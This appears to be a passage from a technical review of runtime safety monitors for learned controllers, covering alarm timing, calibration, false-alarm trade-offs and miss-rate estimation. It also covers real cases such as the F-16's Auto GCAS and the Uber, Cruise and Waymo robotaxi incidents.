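*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured when this happens for simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models. The researchers saved the complete state of each run every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from each saved state at least four times, with small random disturbances, and recorded how often the robot still completed its task. They counted a state as recoverable if the estimated chance of success was at least 50%.

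In one set of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained a state from which the controller could recover by simply continuing. The last such state came at a median of step 44 out of 220. With a scripted manoeuvre, in which the robot paused, released any object it was holding and pulled back before trying again, 33 runs had a recoverable state and the median rose to step 64. A monitor that raised an alarm when the robot's hand stopped moving detected 88% of the failures in this setting, but on average only at step 133.

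Every monitor in the study raised more than half of its alarms after the last state from which continuing could still have worked. The monitors were not necessarily slow, because alarms raised at random times were also late in about 73% of cases for one of the two controllers. Many runs left little time for a warning. A better backup controller can extend that time, but the scripted manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable runs in some other settings. Engineers therefore have to test each intervention on the machine it is meant for.

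Prediction can let a monitor raise the alarm earlier. Tsai and Hariri also tested a monitor that checked only the mission's current state. It detected faults in 41% of runs, but the car completed only 44% of its missions, because the alarms often came after the mission had become hard to save.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends setting a required response and a deadline for every condition a monitor checks. Engineers can then test whether an alarm leaves enough time to respond. *Dual Stress* reports such a test, in which braking at the alarm prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. The test did not yet include the same braking at times without an alarm, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing.

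### Calibration that no longer fits

Engineers usually choose a monitor's alarm threshold from recorded data, and that threshold can be wrong for new conditions even if the monitor computes its score correctly. Suppose hazards in daylight have an average score of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 8. If the scores are normally distributed, it misses 2.3% of hazards. If darkness lowers the average to 8.5 and the standard deviation stays the same, it misses 31%.

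Changed conditions can also make a monitor raise more false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested a monitor that reads a robot controller's internal values. They set its threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but on new tasks it gave them in 26.5% of successful runs.

When scores fall, the monitor raises fewer alarms, which operators can easily mistake for an improvement, whereas a rise in false alarms attracts attention. Engineers therefore need labelled runs from the new conditions, including some in which the monitor raised no alarm. They can recalibrate on these runs, or reweight older data if they know how the conditions have changed.

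### The trade between misses and false alarms

Lowering a monitor's alarm threshold catches more hazards but also flags more safe situations. A guarantee on one type of error, missed hazards or false alarms, does not limit the other. For example, Giacobbe and colleagues guarantee their certificate monitor's false-alarm rate but describe its accuracy as an empirical claim.

An error rate that looks low for a single frame can be unworkable in operation. A monitor that checks 10 frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If nearly all the frames are safe and the false-positive rate is 5%, the monitor wrongly flags about 1,800 frames an hour, or one every two seconds.

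The number of false alarms depends on how the flagged frames are grouped. If they come in blocks of ten and the monitor treats each block as one alarm, there are 180 false alarms an hour. If each frame has an independent 5% chance of an error, a rule that requires three flagged frames in a row leaves about 36,000 × 0.05³ = 4.5 false alarms an hour. The same rule would remove none of the 180 alarms caused by blocks of ten. Successive camera frames look alike, so their errors tend to come in blocks. As with EvoEye, waiting for two more frames also delays the alarm.

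Grouping also makes detection look better, because one flagged frame is enough to count a hazard as detected. On the motorway, for example, EvoEye flagged only about half of the dangerous frames but raised an alarm before every collision. Per-frame and per-run results therefore can't be compared directly.

When hazards are rare, most alarms are false even if the monitor is good. Suppose real hazards occur once every ten hours, and the monitor detects 95% of them but also raises 180 false alarms an hour. Then only about one alarm in 1,900 is real. People who receive such alarms will probably stop responding to them, and a car that brakes for each one creates new dangers.

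Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms are worth accepting when an alarm makes a robot stop and restart its task. They set the cost of a restart at 1 and the running time of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. The break-even false-alarm rate is

(failures per successful attempt) × (average saving per failure) / (cost of a false alarm).

In one setting, 13.7% of attempts failed, or 0.159 for every successful one. The monitor that checked for a lack of movement saved an average of 0.079 per failure by stopping failed attempts early, while each false alarm lost 1.24. The monitor was therefore worth using only if it interrupted less than 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24 = 1.0% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7.25%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have been worth using only if it interrupted less than about 3%.

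The failures in this study only wasted time. If a failure could injure someone, preventing it would matter far more, and a much higher rate of false alarms could be acceptable.

### Measuring safety gained and availability lost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that describe a monitor's effect on the whole machine. Designers first define a safety score and a mission score for what follows each prediction. They then compare the average scores:

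- Safety gain is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
- Residual hazard is the safety score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the monitor minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor. All three results depend on how the designers define the scores. Guerin and colleagues showed this with a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. The team ran 53 simulations with image faults such as smoke, glare and missing pixels, and scored the same monitor in two ways.

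| What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three quarters of frame-level errors and wrongly rejected few frames, but it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame caused a large loss. The loss would be smaller for a car that could resume driving after a false alarm. The simulation also let the car stop instantly, so the safety gain would be smaller on a road.

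False alarms can reduce safety as well as availability. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor for a drone that has to choose an emergency landing site. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they scored each candidate site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site where the drone would land. If the monitor rejects a safe site and there is no other, the drone has to open its parachute wherever it is.

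A monitor with a higher detection rate can still lead to worse outcomes. When Tsai and Hariri's mission monitor looked one step ahead, it detected 97% of predicted mission faults, and the car completed 52% of its missions. When it looked four steps ahead, it detected 86%, and the car completed 72%. The monitor intervened about three times as often with one-step prediction, but too late to save many missions.

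The test data can make a monitor look better than it is. In the study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed run lasted the full 220 steps, so a score that only counted elapsed steps separated failures from successes perfectly. The monitor that checked for a lack of movement had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole runs, but only 0.637 over the early part of each run, when an alarm would have been more useful.

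### Why miss rates are hard to estimate

The accuracy of an estimated miss rate depends on the number of hazards in the test, not on the hours of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of hazards, engineers need 299 hazards with no misses, or 473 with one miss. If a type of hazard occurs once in 1,000 hours, collecting 299 examples would take about 299,000 hours, or 34 years of continuous driving by one car. In that time, a monitor that runs ten times a second would check more than ten billion frames, so engineers would know its false-positive rate very precisely.

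Missed hazards are also hard to find in the records. If a car passes close to a pedestrian without an alarm or a collision, nothing marks the event. Somebody has to search recordings in which the monitor raised no alarm, or compare them with data from another sensor.

Engineers can produce hazards in a simulator instead, but the overall miss rate then depends on the mix they choose. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of stopped vehicles and 40% of pedestrians. It misses 4.9% of hazards in a test with nine stopped vehicles for every pedestrian, and 20.5% in a test with equal numbers. Measuring a separate miss rate for each type of hazard avoids this problem, but each rate requires its own sample, and the miss rate for any type that nobody simulated remains unknown.

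If engineers have a probabilistic model of the machine and its surroundings, they can check the monitor against the model instead of counting misses. *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025) searches all sequences of observations up to a chosen length for the riskiest one that raises no alarm. If that sequence's risk is below the permitted level, the monitor misses no unsafe sequence up to that length in the model. The search can cover sequences too rare to appear in any test. But if the camera in the model never mistakes a pedestrian for a statue, the search would not reveal the two cases that FAME missed.

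## Monitors in service in aircraft and road vehicles

Since 2014, F-16 fighter jets have carried a monitor that can take control from the pilot. Automated cars have a worse record, which crash investigators and regulators have documented in detail.

### The F-16's ground collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects human pilots, not learned controllers. A pilot can faint in a tight turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain, and a disoriented pilot can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 G. The jet fell from over 3 miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the aircraft upright, pulled it into a climb and levelled it off.

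The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored terrain map. If the path leads into the ground, the system prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs at 5 G and returns control once the path is safe.

Its designers set three priorities, in this order: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so early recoveries would disrupt their missions. The system therefore acts "at the last instant", according to AFRL, the US Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. Unlike earlier systems, the system bases its decision on the calculated time to impact, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

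A simplified calculation shows why a fixed minimum height would not work. Suppose a jet at 250 m/s takes 1 s to roll upright and then pulls up with an acceleration of 39 m/s² after allowing for gravity. The pull-up follows a circle of radius 250²/39 ≈ 1,600 m. In a 45° dive, the jet loses 177 m during the roll and about 470 m during the pull-up, so it must start recovering at about 650 m. In a 10° dive, it loses only 43 m and 24 m, so it can start at about 70 m. An alarm fixed at 650 m would make low flying impossible. In two real cases over Nevada, the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet (790 and 1,220 m) above the ground, according to Popular Science.

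Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes test pilots flying low over the desert to look for unnecessary recoveries. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights, with no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 560, and the result covers only the kinds of dive that the pilots flew.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives a count of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. It is not always clear whether the system or the pilot recovered the aircraft. The student's instructor could not tell at first, and a cockpit recording settled the question. Both pilots over Nevada woke during the pull-up and helped complete it.

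AFRL also states that flying into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that the system can prevent 98% of these. Checking the 98% figure would require knowing how many crashes the system failed to prevent. Its success rate would be 92% if it missed one crash for every 12 it prevented, and 50% if it missed as many as it prevented. Pete Mapes, the military doctor whose research led the Air Force to adopt the system, had a similar problem in 2003. The accident study he received did not include flying hours, so he had to collect them himself to calculate accident rates.

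Auto GCAS could guard a learned controller much as it guards a pilot, because it checks the aircraft's path and not the reasoning behind it. But it returns control after each recovery, which suits a pilot who has regained consciousness better than a learned controller with a persistent fault. Its task is also unusually easy to define, because terrain, unlike pedestrians, does not move and engineers can map it in advance.

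### Unmanned and AI-flown aircraft

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a demonstration with a neural network for taxiing an aircraft. The engineers built a safety architecture around the network, based on the aviation standard ASTM F3269, with several kinds of monitor. The system stayed safe despite the network's defects. This is evidence that the architecture can contain those defects, but it does not show how often the monitors would miss a hazard in regular service.

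Fitting monitors to a large aircraft also raises practical problems. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) report on three years of work with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter. They wrote monitors in RTLola and flew some of them with the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kg and has a range of 40 km. Before a flight test, a monitor had to work on recorded flight data, in simulation and on the aircraft's own hardware.

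The data arrived in a different format at almost every stage. Recorded flights came as tables, while the monitor in a test flight received messages over a network. The engineers kept the specification unchanged and built an adapter that translates the aircraft's data for the monitor, because changing the specification for each format would have required checking its correctness again each time. When the monitor starts, the adapter checks that the aircraft supplies every signal the specification needs. This check detects missing signals, but not sensors that deliver wrong values.

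One monitor uses rotor speeds and other readings to determine the drone's current phase of flight. In the flight test, it ran in the ground station and checked that the readings always matched some phase. Some monitors did not reach flight testing. Volocopter's safety target is one failure per billion flight hours. No test programme could confirm this, because it would take about three billion hours without a failure.

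In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 under VENOM, a programme of the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that a test pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can take control with a switch. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the pilot is both the decision module and the backup controller.

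This arrangement suits a test, because a pilot can recognise mistakes for which nobody has written a rule. However, a jet at 250 m/s travels 500 m if the pilot takes 2 s to notice a problem and reach the switch. The pilot can also faint in a hard turn, which is the problem that led to Auto GCAS. DARPA wants the research to lead to teams of uncrewed aircraft, which will have nobody on board to use a switch.

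### The Uber accident in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. It approached at about 20 m/s, the speed in the braking example. The table is based on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

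| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Switched between these two predictions |
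| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back braking for 1 s |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the system never predicted that she would cross the road. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. Uber's design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

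Uber's system could have stopped the car within its ordinary braking limits if it had made a correct prediction 3.9 s before the impact, when the woman was still 74 m away. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 m to stop, plus 6 m if the brakes respond after 0.3 s.

If avoiding a collision required harder braking than this, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the system still could not avoid the collision after that second, it was designed not to apply full braking just to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 17 m/s. Police calculated that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. With the same 0.3 s delay,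 full braking from 1.2 s before the impact would have reduced the speed to about 9 m/s.

The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. These results may be optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the top speed at which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and the car was travelling slightly faster than that until about a second before impact.

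That left only the operator to intervene, and the operator was looking down towards a mobile phone from 6 s until about 1 s before the impact. The driving system gave no alert when it detected the emergency. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

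The monitoring chain therefore failed after detection. The software did not turn its detections into a correct prediction, and when it finally identified the danger, it withheld the intervention. Uber had also disabled the independent backup, and its human monitor was not watching the road. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's emergency braking available, kept each object's history when the software reclassified it, and allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact.

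### The Cruise accident in San Francisco, 2023

In the Cruise accident, the car detected the collision but chose a dangerous response. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. It hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate and published a redacted version of the findings (Cruise, 2024). The times below are relative to when the Cruise car hit the pedestrian on 2 October 2023.

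1. At −2.9 s, a Nissan driven by a person hit the pedestrian in the neighbouring lane. The Cruise car was tracking both but had not considered that they might collide.
2. At −0.78 s, the pedestrian landed in front of the Cruise car, which was 6.55 m from the point of impact.
3. At −0.25 s, the car's software sent commands to brake and steer because it had detected an obstacle. The car hit the pedestrian at 8.3 m/s.
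4. The lidar sensors used to locate the impact could see only the pedestrian's raised leg. The collision detector wrongly concluded that the pedestrian was beside the car.
5. At 1.78 s, the car came to a stop. It began to move again 0.05 s later, because its programmed response to this kind of side collision was to pull over.
6. The car dragged the pedestrian about 6 m, at up to 3.4 m/s.
7. At 5.8 s, a mismatch between the wheel speeds triggered a fault response, and the car stopped for good at 8.8 s.

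The collision detector is a runtime monitor. It raised an alarm at the right moment but misclassified the collision, and so selected the wrong recovery. If it had classified the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software kept searching for a place to stop.

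A monitor for mechanical and software faults ended the manoeuvre. It responded to the wheel speeds without detecting the person under the car. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that without this fault response the car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet (30 m).

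Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian should not move again without at least a remote operator's permission. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 s, but by then it was already pulling over. Koopman also criticises the term "minimal risk condition", which the industry uses for the goal of such a manoeuvre, because it means only a stable stop and does not guarantee minimal risk.

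Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian. But Exponent also calculates that a brake command 0.78 s before impact would have prevented contact. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.1 s before that point, a long time for a computer, so Exponent's figures support Koopman's view that an earlier response could have prevented the impact.

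In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise said in the recall documents that the car's response to a collision depends on where the impact occurred, how severe it seems and who else is involved. The same fault could therefore recur whenever a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of a car.

Cruise also had problems with false alarms. NHTSA investigated its cars for braking hard without warning. It closed the case after Cruise updated the software on its whole US fleet and presented data showing that hard braking had become less common.

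### Robotaxi recalls in 2025 and 2026

Some faults appear only when a company reviews its whole fleet's behaviour. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too soon. A software update had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Some cars then determined that they were blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved to clear the road.

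Waymo began releasing the update on 20 August 2025 and deployed it widely in mid-September. It found the first known case on 22 September through its monitoring of cars in service. NHTSA, however, opened its investigation after a media report about one car, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo corrected the software on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first case, and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

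Waymo's chronology does not mention any onboard alarm. A simple rule could have caught many of these cases: once the car has stopped for a school bus, it must not move until the bus retracts its stop arm. Waymo has since described an onboard layer that checks planned movements against traffic laws, but it is unclear from the recall report whether these cars had it. Waymo found the fault through fleet monitoring and was able to repair every car, but this monitoring could not stop cars from driving past buses before the repair.

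The problem continued after the repair. According to Government Technology, the Austin school district complained that Waymo's software updates were not working. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on a case from 12 January 2026, after the recall. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

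Up to that point, the car behaved as a monitor's designer would want, because it detected its own uncertainty, stopped and requested help. The failure was in the human's answer. A rule that kept the car stationary until its own sensors confirmed that the arms had retracted would have prevented the violation, but the car might then wait a long time whenever it misread a bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the mistake was not unique to automated cars.

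Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a later recall of cars that, on faster roads, could slow down without stopping after detecting a potentially impassable flooded lane. An evaluation that counted only correct detections would have scored this as a success, even though the response was too weak.

Recall reports may also describe software that has already been replaced. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025 for 1,212 vehicles, covers software versions older than a November 2024 release.

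### What the rules require and what the records leave out

Aviation rules focus on how engineers develop and check a monitor. Baumeister and colleagues explain that Volocopter follows the ARP4754b standard, which requires consistency between an aircraft's intended use, requirements, design and implementation. Engineers must validate a safety-critical monitor as rigorously as the components it monitors. ASTM F3269 adds requirements for the switch and the backup controller.

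UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane keeping systems to check themselves for failures while they operate and to record events such as emergency manoeuvres and requests for the driver to take over. Manufacturers must also monitor safety-related incidents after the cars are sold and report critical ones to the approval authority.

The US rules used in the Cruise and Waymo cases apply mainly after something has gone wrong. Companies report crashes under NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 and safety defects under Part 573 of the federal vehicle regulations. Neither procedure specifies what an onboard monitor must check or how many hazards it may miss.

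Such records cannot provide a miss rate, because they leave out missed hazards that did not lead to a crash. Crash reports also leave out successful interventions, because no crash occurs. The number of published incidents therefore depends partly on how many are observed. The bus in the January case carried cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but most near misses on the road happen with no such camera present.

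Regulators may get incomplete information about even a serious accident. The day after the San Francisco accident, Cruise staff played or tried to play a full video to officials but did not point out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California's vehicle regulator said it learned of the dragging from another agency.
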